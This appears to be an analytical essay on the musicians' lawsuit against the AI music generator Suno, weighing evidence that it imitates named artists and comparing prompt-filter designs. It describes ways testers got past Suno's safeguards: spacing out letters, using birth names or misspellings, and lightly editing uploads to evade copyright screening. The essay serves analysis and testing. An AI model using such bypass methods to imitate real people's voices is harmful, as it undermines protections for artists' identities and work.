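Isbell and colleagues describe songs that Suno generated for about twenty musicians and bands. In nearly every case somebody typed only a name, and the lawyers kept the song with its description and cover image. The songs came from versions 4.5 (May 2025), 5 (September 2025) and 5.5 (March 2026). Isbell and colleagues don't date the individual runs, but those on version 5.5 must fall in the five months before the suit.

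Isbell's own name produced an Americana song titled "Paper Bell", according to Consequence's *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities*. The table lists nine of the other demonstrations. Many of the lawyers' comparisons concern only the genre or the instruments, so the last column shows whether they liken the singing to the artist's own voice.

| Name | What the filter did | Version | Music | Do the lawyers hear the artist's voice? |
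|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy Guy | Accepted it | 4.5 and 5.5 | Electric Chicago blues | Yes: timbre, register and phrasing |
| Carly Simon | Accepted it | 5 and 5.5 | Soft 1970s rock and pop | They don't mention the voice |
| Mavis Staples | Accepted it | 5 | Gospel soul | They only quote Suno's description of it |
| Israel Kamakawiwo'ole | Accepted it | 5.5 | Hawaiian folk with ukulele | Nobody sings |
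| The Chicks | Accepted it | 5 and 5.5 | Country-pop with fiddle | They mention only layered female harmonies |
| Lonnie Rashid Lynn (Common's birth name) | Accepted it | 5.5 | Hip-hop with soul vocals behind it | They don't compare the voices |
| Taylor Swift | Replaced it, but accepted it with spaces between the letters | Not stated | Break-up song | They don't mention the voice |
| Tom Waits | Replaced it, but accepted it with spaces | 4.5 and 5.5 | Blues rock | Yes: gravelly and half-growled |
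| Hector Lavoe | Replaced it and produced a song anyway | Not stated | Salsa | Yes: bright and slightly nasal |

The lawyers give the most detail about Buddy Guy. On a paid account, version 5.5 responded to the prompt "Buddy Guy" with "Stone Blues in My Shoes", a slow shuffle at about 74 beats per minute with overdriven guitar and stabbing piano. The lawyers compare its vocals with Guy's recording "Damn Right, I've Got the Blues". The free version 4.5 responded to the same prompt with "South Side Shuffle", whose description includes the phrase "male vocals dripping attitude".

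The lawyers report much less about Carly Simon and Mavis Staples, whose names Suno also accepted as typed. For Simon, they only quote Suno's descriptions of two songs, "Blue Umbrella" and "Old Boat Radio". One of Suno's descriptions for Staples mentions a "smoky and resolute" lead vocal, but the lawyers don't claim that the singer sounds like her.

Suno accepted Swift's and Waits's names only with spaces between the letters. Swift's name produced a break-up song, "Paper Crown", with a picture of a crown on a table. Version 5.5 made "Tin Cup Psalm" from Waits's name, and the lawyers say it reproduces his voice more faithfully than the older version's "Gravel in Your Coffee". Adding spaces also worked for Michael Jackson, Bruno Mars and Bad Bunny. The lawyers report that Snoop Dogg's name produced songs titled "Blue Bandana" both with spaces and as he spells it, so the spaces may not have mattered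 in his case.

A filter that blocks stage names can still let birth names through. Given the rapper Common's birth name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, Suno produced a hip-hop song with a chorus about the name ("Three names, one man"). The lawyers compare it with a song generated from the name of Chief Keef, another Chicago rapper. That song was harsh and bleak, like drill, the kind of rap he made popular. This is the closest the lawyers get to a controlled comparison, although Chief Keef's song came from version 5 and his name was entered with spaces inserted.

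When the lawyers entered Hector Lavoe's name, the filter caught and replaced it, and Suno produced "Baila sin Miedo", a salsa song with congas, piano and brass. The lawyers say the song imitates Lavoe's voice. When they put spaces in his name, they got another salsa song, which opens with a man yelling "Hector Lavoe".

Version 5.5 had made "Feather Count", a fast country-pop song, from the prompt "The Chicks". Suno's paid plan lets users save a song's vocals as a voice and reuse it, so the lawyers saved the vocals from "Feather Count" and added an old advertising line for Ford, then one for Popeyes, a fried-chicken chain. Each line produced two clips of 18 to 25 seconds in the same style as the song.

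Such a clip could plausibly run in a radio advertisement. Whether listeners would think The Chicks had endorsed Ford depends on how much "Feather Count" sounded like the trio, and the only similarities the lawyers cite are the harmonies, the guitar and the fiddle. The fiddle also appears in the jingles, either because the saved voice carried over some of the backing or because the lawyers kept the old style tags. A listener who thought of The Chicks might therefore be responding to the fiddle as much as to the singing.

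### What journalists found for themselves

Much of the press coverage of the suit repeated the musicians' demonstrations, sometimes without clearly attributing them. Trigger (2026), in *Jason Isbell Leads New Class Action Lawsuit Against Suno AI*, states as fact that users can get past the filter by asking for an artist's "tone and phrasing" or by typing the legal name of a performer who uses a stage name. Both methods match examples in the complaint (a tutorial about Justin Bieber and the song generated from Common's birth name), and Trigger describes no separate test.

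In NewsChannel 5's *Nashville musicians fight back as AI music generators face lawsuit*, a Nashville television reporter types Isbell's name into Suno, asks for a song in his style and gets one within seconds. The reporter doesn't say whether it sounded like Isbell, which version made it or whether Suno announced that it had replaced the name. Suno says it replaces artists' names, so one would expect it to produce a song. The test therefore shows only that Suno no longer refuses such requests outright.

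In an older test, from mid-2024, a writer for GZERO Media also judged whether the songs sounded like the artists. The writer asked the free version of Suno for a hip-hop song about heartbreak in the style of Ms. Lauryn Hill. Suno blocked the request, then accepted it with a slightly shorter form of her name. It also blocked Bon Iver but accepted Justin Vernon, the band's singer. The writer found that neither song sounded anything like the artist. When the writer asked Udio, a rival generator, for a Lauryn Hill song, the beat and the lyrics, but not the voice, seemed much closer to hers.

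So in 2024 a name could get past Suno's filter and have no effect that this listener noticed. One would expect this if the audio model had never learned names, as Suno maintains. But two songs are little evidence, and the model may have been too weak at the time to imitate anyone.

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against training AI on unlicensed music, got a different result with version 3. In *Suno is a music AI company aiming to generate $120 billion*, he found that Suno refused well-known names but accepted a slight misspelling of Eminem's, and then appeared to generate vocals that sounded like the rapper. The prompt also asked for a rap song, so the genre isn't evidence that Suno was imitating Eminem, though the voice might be.

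Newton-Rex is also unusually open about how he picked his examples. He never generated many tracks from one prompt, and the ones he published were generally among the first two. That makes a chance resemblance less likely, although he doesn't say how many other prompts he tried. He offers the songs as indications of what Suno trained on, a more modest aim than proving it can impersonate Eminem.

In April 2026 Terrence O'Brien of The Verge tested a different safeguard, Suno's screening of uploads. We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* (2026) reports that he used well-known recordings, including Beyoncé's "Freedom" and Black Sabbath's "Paranoid". Suno did not recognize them after he made light edits in free software, and he could then reverse the edits in Suno Studio, the company's paid audio editor. Suno generated new tracks from them that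 were very close to the originals in arrangement and feel.

heise online's *Suno* adds some detail. Newer versions of the model changed individual elements more than older ones did, but the structure of the original stayed recognizable. Suno blocked exact copies of known lyrics and missed ones with small changes in spelling, which it would then sing. Some songs by lesser-known independent artists got through with no changes at all, presumably because the databases behind the screening didn't contain them. Suno also seemed to check material only when a user uploaded it and not when the user exported the result, so an imitation could travel on to a streaming service.

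O'Brien's test is good evidence against Suno's claim that its screening keeps other people's work out, but it has little to do with artist names. If a user uploads "Freedom" and gets back something close to it, the resemblance comes from the upload. Even a perfect imitation of Beyoncé's singing would not show that Suno's model had her voice stored under her name, because the user had just given Suno a recording of it.

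Two researchers found another gap when they used simple prompts to get Remi, Suno's lyric-writing model, to reproduce the words of well-known songs, including "Take It Easy" by the Eagles and "American Pie" by Don McLean. In some cases it produced the entire lyric. According to CMU's *Suno AI's faulty guardrails*, the accompanying music often bore no resemblance to the original.

### The record labels' tests of 2024

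Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio on 24 June 2024 over recordings they believed the two companies had copied for training. The labels had no direct access to the training data, so they tried to infer its contents from the generated songs. Because Suno refused artists' names at that time, they used what they called "targeted prompts", which described a recording by its decade, topic, genre and some features of the artist. For some songs they also supplied the original lyrics.

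404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* reproduces one such prompt. The prompt lists 1950s rock and roll, rhythm and blues, a 12-bar blues, rockabilly and an energetic male singer with a guitar. Suno returned a song titled "Deep down in Louisiana close to New Orle". The title is the opening of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", cut off after 40 characters, as if software had taken it from lyrics that somebody pasted in. The labels argue that the song copies the distinctive rhythm of Berry's chorus and has the same melodic shape on "go, Johnny, go, go".

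Part of that resemblance is to be expected because the lyrics were supplied. Those words fit a fast 12-bar blues in only a few ways, so a band that had never heard the record might land near Berry's rhythm, but it would be less likely to find his melody. The example therefore supports the labels' suspicion that Suno trained on "Johnny B. Goode", as far as one song can. However, the labels point to similarities in rhythm and melody, which don't show whether the singer sounds like Chuck Berry.

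The labels compared at least one output with a particular singer. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators*, which covers the suits against both Suno and Udio, quotes a prompt for a smooth Canadian male singer of 2004 jazz pop that also contains the word "Buble". The labels maintain that the output sounds like Michael Bublé. Because the prompt included his surname without the accent, the test doesn't show that a description alone could make the generator imitate him.

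The labels also gave the court a thumb drive of generated songs. Shulman responded to the suit in Dazed that Suno's technology makes "completely new outputs" instead of memorizing old ones, and that this is why the company doesn't allow prompts that refer to specific artists. The Music Universe's *Record companies file landmark copyright infringement cases against responsible AI companies* quotes a spokesperson for the RIAA, the labels' trade association, who answered that Suno had "literally been caught on tape" doing the memorizing he denied. The labels' Berry prompt, as 404 Media gives it, contained no artist's name, so a ban on names would not have stopped it.

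A few months later, in September 2024, the owner of a much smaller catalog tried a more direct request. John Emanuele, half of the duo The American Dollar, took out a paid Suno subscription and asked for songs that sounded like particular tracks by his band, which he named. Radio Facts reports that his company, Poseidon Wave Media, later sued over what it calls "indisputable similarities" between the results and the originals. Shulman had written in August 2024 that Suno disallowed artist-based descriptions, but the filter may have treated "the American dollar" as a reference to money. The duo's music is instrumental, so these requests couldn't show whether Suno imitates singers.

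### Voices, genres, lyrics and pictures

Of their twenty or so acts, the musicians' lawyers clearly say that the generated singer sounds like the real one only for Isbell, Guy, Waits and Lavoe. They also report hearing Snoop Dogg's "smooth and sly delivery" and Bad Bunny's mixture of rapping and singing, which fall somewhere between voice and style. For the other acts, they describe genres, instruments, lyrics and pictures.

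The four cases are not equally strong. Isbell's rests on little more than a country twang. Waits's looks stronger because hardly anyone sounds like him, but an unusual voice is also easy to describe. Suno's description of the older Waits song uses the phrase "half-sung, half-growled", and a model that had never connected his name with a recording might produce a passable growl from that. Simon and Swift would make a harder test, because it is difficult to describe in a few words how either differs from other good singers. The lawyers make no claim about the voice for either.

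The Guy songs may be the best evidence of voice imitation in the complaint. Suno's description for version 5.5 calls the vocals conversational and raw, which describes their delivery but not their timbre, so it doesn't explain the timbre if it really is Guy's. The lawyers also report a likeness in the older version's song, so a chance resemblance would have had to occur twice. Still, an elderly-sounding bluesman over an overdriven guitar could be a type of performer rather than Guy in particular, and the only people known to have compared the songs with his singing are on his side of the dispute.

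Suno says that name replacement leaves only general style words, which for Lavoe would presumably be "salsa" and perhaps a few related tags. Yet the lawyers hear his voice in the Lavoe song too. The name may have reached some other part of the system, or the replacement tags may have been more specific than Suno's public examples. Or the generator may have received little more than "salsa" and produced one of the many bright, nasal voices that suit the genre. In that case, the lawyers may have heard Lavoe because they had just typed his name, which would cast some doubt on what they heard in the other songs.

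The evidence on genre is much stronger. For "Jon Langford", Suno's versions 5 and 5.5 both produced a cross between punk and country, which is what he plays, though nothing in the name suggests it. "Less Than Jake" gave ska-punk, the band's genre. A system that was guessing would not do this well across two dozen songs. The musicians have at least shown convincingly that something in Suno's product connects these names with these kinds of music.

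The tests have not shown that Suno's information about artists came from recordings. The description that Suno generated for Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven mentions quirky late-1980s alternative rock with occasional accordion and fiddle. The lawyers say it is reminiscent of a 1988 *New York Times* concert review. They offer this as proof that Suno captured the band's identity, but it supports the company's position at least as well, because a language model could have learned all of it from old reviews without any recordings.

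The same goes for most of the lyrics. Michael Jackson's name produced two dance tracks titled "Glovebox Moonwalk", whose lyrics mention the moonwalk and a glove. Bruno Mars, who had a hit with "24K Magic", got "24K Trouble". Suno very likely recognized who these people were. But the lyrics come from language models, and the lawyers don't claim that the singer on "Glovebox Moonwalk" sounds like Jackson. The two researchers' results with Remi had the right words over the wrong music, so lyrics that fit an artist may not mean that the music does too.

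Some of the lyrics don't show that the artist was recognized. "Feather Count" has a chorus about "Chicks, chicks", which somebody could write from the band's name without having heard of the band. Similarly, "Three names, one man" describes the words "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", and the title "Paper Bell" may only play on the last syllable of "Isbell".

The cover images vary even more in how closely they match the artist, and none of them is evidence of how a song sounds. A white glove is specific to Michael Jackson, and a saxophone under palm trees is fairly specific to the Florida saxophonist Ed Calle. Other connections are weaker. The lawyers interpret a picture of shoes and coffee as someone heading to an early church service, which they connect with Mavis Staples, and they take a suitcase by a kitchen door to stand for the blues of Buddy Guy. They compare a smoky room with a bare wooden floor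 to a show that Guy Forsyth played in Austin in October 2023, but such a room would suit almost any blues singer.

The results for the instrumentalists show how loosely Suno can connect a name with what a musician does. Suno seems to have put words to at least one of the two songs it made from Calle's name, since its description mentions "ad-lib sax stabs between lines". Calle has played on more than 1,700 albums, but in that song the saxophone apparently only accompanies an anonymous singer. Israel Kamakawiwo'ole is best known for singing "Somewhere Over the Rainbow" to a ukulele, yet his name produced two ukulele pieces with no singing. The lawyers present both cases as successes. The songs do match the musicians' genres, but they are rather odd evidence that Suno uses a person's identity.

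### What the tests leave out

The biggest gap in the lawyers' tests is the lack of comparison songs. They typed "Israel Kamakawiwo'ole" and got Hawaiian music, but they didn't report trying an invented Hawaiian name. A generator that had never encountered the singer might still produce Hawaiian music based on the spelling. A made-up Hispanic name might well yield salsa or Latin jazz, and the last word of "Maria Schneider Orchestra" indicates the type of ensemble. Such clues don't explain the results for Langford or Less Than Jake, but some of the more impressive-looking matches may depend less on the particular musician than they seem to.

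The lawyers also didn't report what Suno makes from a genre alone. If someone typed "electric Chicago blues, male vocals" ten times and half of the singers sounded about as much like Buddy Guy as the one on "Stone Blues in My Shoes", his name would have added nothing to the voice. If none of them came close, the case for voice imitation would be much stronger than it is now. The comparison between Common and Chief Keef can't settle this, because it shows only that two rappers with different styles got songs in different styles.

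Nobody outside the lawyers' offices knows how many songs the lawyers made. They call the published demonstrations "a subset" and say they have dozens more on file. Lawyers naturally and properly put their best examples in a complaint, but the success rate can't be estimated from them. Suppose Suno's generator had no information about any artist's voice, and one song in twenty (an invented figure) sounded rather like the named artist by chance. If the lawyers made two songs for each of twenty names, they would still have about two likenesses to show a judge.

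Luck of this kind is a serious concern for the voice results but a minor one for the genre results. The published songs repeatedly match the right genre, and separate runs often agree. Two runs with Mavis Staples's name even produced the same title, "Sunday Shoes". Luck could explain this only if there were a very large number of discarded songs in which her name led to unrelated genres such as techno or polka, and Suno has not claimed that such songs exist.

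Another weakness is that in every test, whoever judged the song knew which name or description had gone into it. People tend to hear what they expect, especially in a voice, where a familiar accent and the right guitar can be enough to suggest a particular singer. The lawyers' readers also know whom to expect, since each song comes with the musician's name and a paragraph on what to listen for. None of the testers asked people who didn't know the prompt to identify the singer.

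Most of the testers also had something to gain. The musicians and labels want damages, and Emanuele was testing a company that his own firm later sued. Elvis Presley's rights holders, who sued in November 2026, have a stake too. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) reports their allegation that Suno lets users imitate his voice. The writer for GZERO had no obvious stake and heard no resemblance. The contrast is weak evidence, because that test involved two songs from a model that Suno has since replaced several times.

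The musicians themselves concede part of this, allowing that a song may fall short of "the true talent it evokes". The admission is limited, because a clumsy impression can still be recognizable. But it does suggest that the lawyers did not expect every listener to be fooled, and readers should be careful about treating the demonstrations as evidence that they claimed otherwise.

*Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno agreed, in its November 2025 settlement with Warner, to retire all models before v6. So outsiders will soon be unable to check these results, for example by entering "Buddy Guy" into version 5.5 again and adding a proper comparison. The musicians' later runs used v6, which is still available, but they also consisted of entering a name and describing the output.

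## Does the system connect a name with a voice?

Someone types "Buddy Guy" and gets a Chicago blues song whose singer, according to the musicians' lawyers, sounds like Buddy Guy. This could happen in at least two ways.

The musicians allege that Suno trained its audio model on recordings with performers' names attached, and that the model therefore learned to link the words "Buddy Guy" with his kind of singing.

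In the translation explanation, the audio model never learned to associate Guy's name with his voice. A language model trained on text about him turns his name into a description such as "electric Chicago blues, raw male vocals" and writes lyrics to match. The audio model then follows that description as it would any other.

Both explanations could be true. Translating the name into a description could supply the genre and the lyrics, while a name the audio model has learned adds the timbre. Even if translation is the only explanation, Suno could still be imitating voices, because a good enough description might lead to one person's voice. The remedies would differ, though, because retraining the audio model without names would fix the problem the musicians describe but wouldn't stop the translation.

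### Gloves, growls and names sung aloud

The songs generated from Michael Jackson's name mention the moonwalk and the white glove, which are visual details. An audio model trained on labeled recordings has little chance to learn about the glove, while any language model's training text mentions it many times. The lawyers also typed "smooth criminal", the title of a Jackson song, and got two songs called "Back Alley Glide". Another run produced a picture of a man in a white suit. Jackson wears a white suit in the "Smooth Criminal" video, which also features an alley.

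Isbell and colleagues argue that the model would have no reason to know such details unless Suno had trained it to. Some model did learn them, but ordinary web text would have been enough to teach it. These results are hard to explain without a language model that recognizes musicians, so some translation almost certainly takes place. This doesn't show whether the audio model recognizes them too.

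The trick of putting spaces between letters supports the same conclusion. Labels on recordings would almost never spell a name "t o m w a i t s", so an audio model trained on names would have had few examples of that spelling. Language models are trained on plenty of garbled text and can often repair it. When the lawyers spaced out Hector Lavoe's name, Suno titled the song "Hector Lavoe", so some part of the system had put the name back together. That part could then have passed the repaired name to the audio model.

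In that song, a man also yells the name at the start. The audio model has to receive a name in the lyrics to sing or shout it, so it can't be true, as the translation explanation claims, that the model never receives names. This probably doesn't matter in most cases, because the model receives the name as words to pronounce and not as a label for a sound. But some performers say their own names on their records. *The Artist is Present* (Coelho, 2025) mentions record-industry reports of generated songs that contained Jason Derulo's vocal signature, which is his own name. If Suno's training lyrics included those words, the model could have connected "Jason Derulo" with his voice even after Suno had deleted every artist field. This would affect rappers much more than country singers, who seldom name themselves in a song.

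The descriptions that Suno displays are less informative. The one for Carly Simon, "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter", reads like a language model's summary of an encyclopedia entry, but Suno could display the same text even if its audio model had learned her name.

The paired-name explanation seems to account better for only one set of results, the claimed vocal likenesses. It is easy to describe a gravelly voice in words but hard to specify a particular singer's. If listeners could pick out Guy from several bluesmen who fit the same description, the description probably wasn't the only source of the likeness. The lawyers also hear "a marked jump in vocal fidelity" between the two Tom Waits songs, from versions 4.5 and 5.5. The newer audio model may have a stronger link between his name and his voice, or it may just be better at producing a growl when prompted for one.

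### What Suno attached to the recordings

Suno denies using artists' names in its training metadata, and no outsider is known to have checked. The best independent evidence comes from source code that a hacker took from the company, which 404 Media described in July 2026 in *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. Have I Been Pwned, a website that catalogs data breaches, dates the breach to November 2025, but the code appears to be from 2023 and 2024.

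Comments in the code give the sizes of nine datasets. The largest is "ytm_tagged", with 152,162 hours, followed by "youtube_music" with 113,879 and the stock-music library Pond5 with 62,117. The nine total about 382,000 hours. Another file gives a count of 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If those clips make up the "youtube_music" hours, they average about 3.4 minutes each, and at that length all nine datasets would hold roughly 7 million clips. Suno has admitted to training on tens of millions of recordings, so the list is probably incomplete.

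"Ytm_tagged" presumably means YouTube Music recordings with tags, and it makes up 40 percent of the listed hours. The name doesn't show what the tags contained. If they included performers' names, the paired-name explanation would be close to proven for the models of that period. If they were only genres and moods, the dataset would largely match Suno's account.

Suno very likely had artists' names when it assembled its data, because it used Genius, a lyrics website, and software would normally need the title and performer to match a page of lyrics with a recording. But this doesn't show that Suno trained its system on the names. Isbell and colleagues explain that such metadata helps a company identify recordings, sort them and remove duplicates. Suno could have used the names for these tasks and removed them afterwards.

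The leaked code is also older than every Suno version in the musicians' demonstrations, the earliest of which dates from May 2025. The musicians allege, on information and belief, that Suno trained versions 4.5, 5 and 5.5 from scratch or substantially retrained them. If so, Suno could have changed the text attached to the recordings each time. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* suggests that the leak could strengthen Universal's and Sony's copyright case. That seems right, because the labels mainly need to show that Suno copied their recordings, while the musicians' account depends on the text attached to the recordings.

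The complaint describes the training process in much more detail than the leak, but it is weaker evidence. Isbell and colleagues write that the text paired with the audio came either from scraped metadata or from a separate AI product that generates descriptions of recordings. The difference is crucial to this dispute because a machine-written description of "Damn Right, I've Got the Blues" might mention overdriven guitar and a raw male voice without naming Guy.

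The musicians also say that Suno could have paired its audio with descriptions of sound and left out the names, which is essentially what Suno says it did.

### Learning a voice without its name

Leaving singers' names out of the training data wouldn't stop an audio model from learning their voices. Suppose the data includes 150 recordings by an invented singer, Marit Dunmore, none labeled with her name. To predict the next moment of her singing well, the model has to reproduce the grain of her voice and the catch before her high notes, so it learns what such a voice sounds like.

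A resemblance is therefore better evidence that a model trained on an artist's recordings than that those recordings were tagged with the artist's name. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment argue that songs resembling specific artists are "clear evidence" that Suno trained on their recordings. Even if they are right, a model could produce those songs without having been given any artist's name.

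A user would still need words that lead to the voice. As a rough approximation, suppose the model chooses a voice in proportion to how often that voice accompanied similar words in training:

chance of getting the singer ≈ her recordings that fit the description ÷ all recordings that fit it

In an invented example, 200,000 recordings fit "country, female vocals" and 150 of them are Dunmore's. If the generator picked one matching recording at random and copied its voice, the chance of getting hers would be less than one in a thousand. If only 300 recordings fit "slow country waltz, low grainy female vocals, pedal steel" and 90 were hers, the chance would be 30 percent. Real models blend voices rather than picking one, but the calculation suggests that descriptions work best for singers who have many recordings and whose style few others share.

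By that reasoning, Tom Waits's voice should be easy to imitate from a description, and Jason Isbell's should be hard. A convincing imitation of Isbell would therefore be better evidence than one of Waits that the system has learned to connect a name with a voice.

Coelho tested descriptions in place of artist names on Udio, Suno's rival. Udio replaced "Radiohead" with tags such as "art rock" and "male vocalist", so Coelho took more detailed tags from public music databases. The tags for Bon Iver's album *22, A Million* "occasionally" produced songs very close to the band's, including the falsetto and the electronically processed vocals. This is roughly what one would expect if a description makes a voice more likely without selecting it. But Coelho judged the resemblance personally and knew which tags were used, so the assessment may be biased.

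*The Name-Free Gap*, a more controlled study, found that descriptions could recover much of the effect of an artist's name. Its two researchers used MusicGen to make 70 clips each for the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. For each artist, ten clips came from a plain prompt, ten from the same prompt with the artist's name, and fifty from the prompt with added phrases such as "breathy lead timbre". They reused the same random starting points, so that only the words of the prompt differed.

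Overall, adding an artist's name brought the clips closest to that artist's recordings. The names went into MusicGen unchanged, so a music generator can evidently respond to a name without a separate language model rewriting it. The results for Eilish were mixed. On one measure, adding her name did slightly worse than the plain prompt, and the descriptions did best. The software also compared whole clips, so it couldn't separate her voice from the bass, and the researchers ran no listening test.

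A music generator may also link lyrics to an artist. Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Encoder*, studied ACE-Step 1.5, a song generator that anyone can download and inspect. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, without artist labels. Where performers sang their own names, the researchers substituted similar-sounding words. They recorded the network's internal activity and trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from it.

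The classifier was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing and 8.5 percent for a method based only on the words in the lyrics. Its accuracy fell to 11 percent on the finished audio, compared with 45 percent on the artists' original recordings. So some information about the artist carried over from the words into the sound, but most of it was lost. Genre doesn't fully explain this result, because among rock artists alone the classifier still identified the artist for 21 percent of the generated songs, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

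ACE-Step also has a language model that can write a style description from the lyrics, similar to how Suno expands prompts. When Vohra and colleagues switched it on, cover-detection software matched the new songs to the originals more often. In informal listening, though, the researchers noticed that the voice, the singer's apparent gender or the instruments often seemed wrong, so the language model had apparently made the songs sound less like the original singers.

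That counts somewhat against the idea that translation easily recovers a voice, but the comparison with Suno is loose. ACE-Step's language model received only lyrics, and one that received "Tom Waits" could describe the singing in much more detail. The lyrics also came from existing songs, whereas Suno's language models usually write new ones.

Research on memorization tests whether a model reproduces its training data, not whether it connects a name with a voice. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few developers measure memorization. *YuE* (2025), which describes an open song generator, is an exception. Its developers compared 1,200 training examples with songs that the model generated from a 30-second excerpt and the original lyrics. The similarities were far lower than those between cover versions of the same song. But the comparison software was designed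 to detect melody, so a song in Dunmore's exact voice with a new tune could easily pass.

Training-data attribution estimates which recordings most influenced a particular output, and Vohra and colleagues cite several attempts to apply it to generated audio. With access to Suno's weights and data, an expert might be able to show that Isbell's albums strongly influenced "Paper Bell". But that still wouldn't reveal whether his name or a description caused the model to draw on them.

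### Singers missing from v6

Suno's v6 offers a natural experiment that can help separate two explanations. Suno says it built this version from the ground up, supposedly without the older recordings. If a singer's recordings are missing from the new training data, v6 could not have learned to connect that singer's name with their voice.

If the paired-name explanation is right, the name should then have about the same effect in v6 as an invented one. If the translation explanation is right, the genre, instruments and lyrics should fit as well as before, because what a language model has learned about a musician doesn't depend on which music Suno has licensed. The voice should match less closely, especially if the singer's voice is unusual, unless a licensed singer happens to sound similar.

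The two v6 results Houghton reports fit translation well. The song for Franz Nicolay was accordion folk-punk, and the one for Willie Colón was trombone salsa. Both match the musician's genre and instrument, and Houghton mentions no vocal likeness. The lyrics kept the accent in Colón's name, as a language model might. If neither man's recordings were in the training data, the paired-name explanation can't account for these songs.

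It is unclear whether those singers were missing from v6's training data. Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its own user data, which might include recordings that people uploaded and songs that they made with older versions. If some of those songs imitated an unlicensed singer well, v6 could have learned the voice from them. Axios reported that Suno and its partners were already adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists when v6 launched in September. A singer who was missing then may therefore be included now.

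A recognizable unlicensed singer in v6's output would not by itself prove that Suno had used the singer's recordings. It would if, as Isbell and colleagues write in describing how a codec stores sound, the tokens can express everything in the training set and nothing else. But Suno also lets users record a sample of their own voice to influence the singing in their songs, which would make little sense if the system could express only voices from its training data. A model that has learned thousands of voices can presumably produce others that lie between them.

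Comparing two groups of singers on v6 would be more useful. Someone could choose ten whose recordings Warner licensed and ten from Universal with similar genres and fame, then type only their names. Translation should produce the right genre about equally often for both groups. If only the Warner singers' voices were recognizable, that would show that the recordings matter.

Even that result wouldn't show whether the name mattered, because a description could also produce a voice more easily if v6 had learned it. The result might also exaggerate the contrast with older versions. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* cites research in which one family of audio models memorized more when trained on smaller datasets. If Suno's licensed catalog is much smaller than its old collection, v6 may reproduce Warner's singers more closely than older versions did.

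### An experiment that could decide it

A better experiment would make four kinds of songs for each singer. For Buddy Guy, the prompts could be:

- his name and nothing else
- the description Suno displayed beside "Stone Blues in My Shoes", without his name
- the name of another Chicago blues singer
- "electric Chicago blues, male vocals"

The tester would supply the same new lyrics for every song, so that listeners couldn't identify a singer from the words. The tester would keep all the songs, including the failures, and use software to remove the instruments. Listeners who didn't know the prompts would hear each voice and choose which of five Chicago blues singers, including Guy, it most resembled. Random guessing would pick Guy 20 percent of the time.

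Listeners should also hear real recordings of all five singers. If they recognize the real Guy only half the time, a generated voice that they identify as his 40 percent of the time is a very good imitation. The real recordings would also show whether people choose Guy too often because he is the most famous.

The table shows how the results might look in four situations. The figures are invented, and each is the percentage of songs for which listeners choose Guy.

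| What is happening | His name | Suno's description | Another singer's name | Genre only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audio model has learned his name | 60 | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| A description leads to his voice | 45 | 44 | 19 | 21 |
| The name affects only the style | 22 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Suno's usual blues singer sounds like him | 45 | 44 | 43 | 45 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures matters most for the paired-name explanation. If his name scores 60 and the description 30, the name has an effect that the description doesn't. If both score about 45, well above the genre prompt, translation is enough to explain the likeness, and users could get his voice without his name.

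If all the scores were near 20, it would mean that the lawyers thought of Guy when they heard a bluesman because they had typed his name. It would be stranger if the scores were all equally high, because Suno would be producing something like Guy's voice for everyone who asked for Chicago blues.

With 200 songs of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points between two columns, but almost never one of 30. One month of Suno's $24 plan would cover the 800 songs for one singer. The tester should repeat the experiment with perhaps twenty singers, including both ordinary voices like Isbell's and unusual ones.

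Voice-similarity software could score the same songs, and a singer's fame wouldn't bias the scores. But in *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025), who work at Universal, call identifying singers in vocal deepfakes an open research problem. They first filter out poor imitations and then identify the singer in the rest. Filtering first makes sense for catching harmful fakes, but here it would discard the failures that the experiment needs to count. The tester should first check the software against real recordings and then score every song.

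Outsiders would still face a serious difficulty because they can copy only the description that Suno displays, and the audio model may receive a longer one. Using the name could then produce a closer imitation than using the displayed description, even if the audio model had never learned the name, because the hidden text described the singing in more detail.

Suno could remove most of this uncertainty by saving the exact text that reaches the audio model. It could also switch off the filter and the language models and give the audio model "Buddy Guy" directly. If Guy's voice then appeared far more often than with the genre prompt, Suno would have trouble maintaining that its model doesn't connect the name with his voice. If the model produced, say, a dance track with an anonymous tenor, the musicians would have to base their case on translation. Suno can run this test on the versions in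 the original complaint only if it has kept the weights of the models it is retiring.

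## Can a prompt filter stop imitation?

A prompt filter can make imitation rarer but can't prevent it. If a description is enough to make a generator imitate Buddy Guy's voice, users can still get that voice when the filter deletes his name from every prompt. How much rarer imitation becomes depends on how reliably the filter recognizes requests for it and how easily users can get the same song without asking openly. No published study seems to have measured this for singing voices. In studies of image generators, blocking names helped a lot with some subjects and very little with others.

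### From word lists to rewriting

The simplest prompt filter blocks a list of names, and the most thorough one rewrites the user's whole prompt. The table shows how five kinds of filter, from weakest to strongest, would treat some requests if each worked as intended. Marit Dunmore is the invented country singer with the low, grainy voice, and "Last Boat" is her best-known song.

| Prompt | Exact name list | List with normalized spelling | Name recognition by a language model | Judgment of intent | Rewriting of the whole prompt |
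|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marit Dunmore" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Removes the name |
| "marit dunmoor" | Misses | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Removes the name |
| "like the woman who sang Last Boat" | Misses | Misses | Blocks | Blocks | Removes the reference |
| "slow waltz, low grainy female voice, pedal steel" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Makes it vaguer |
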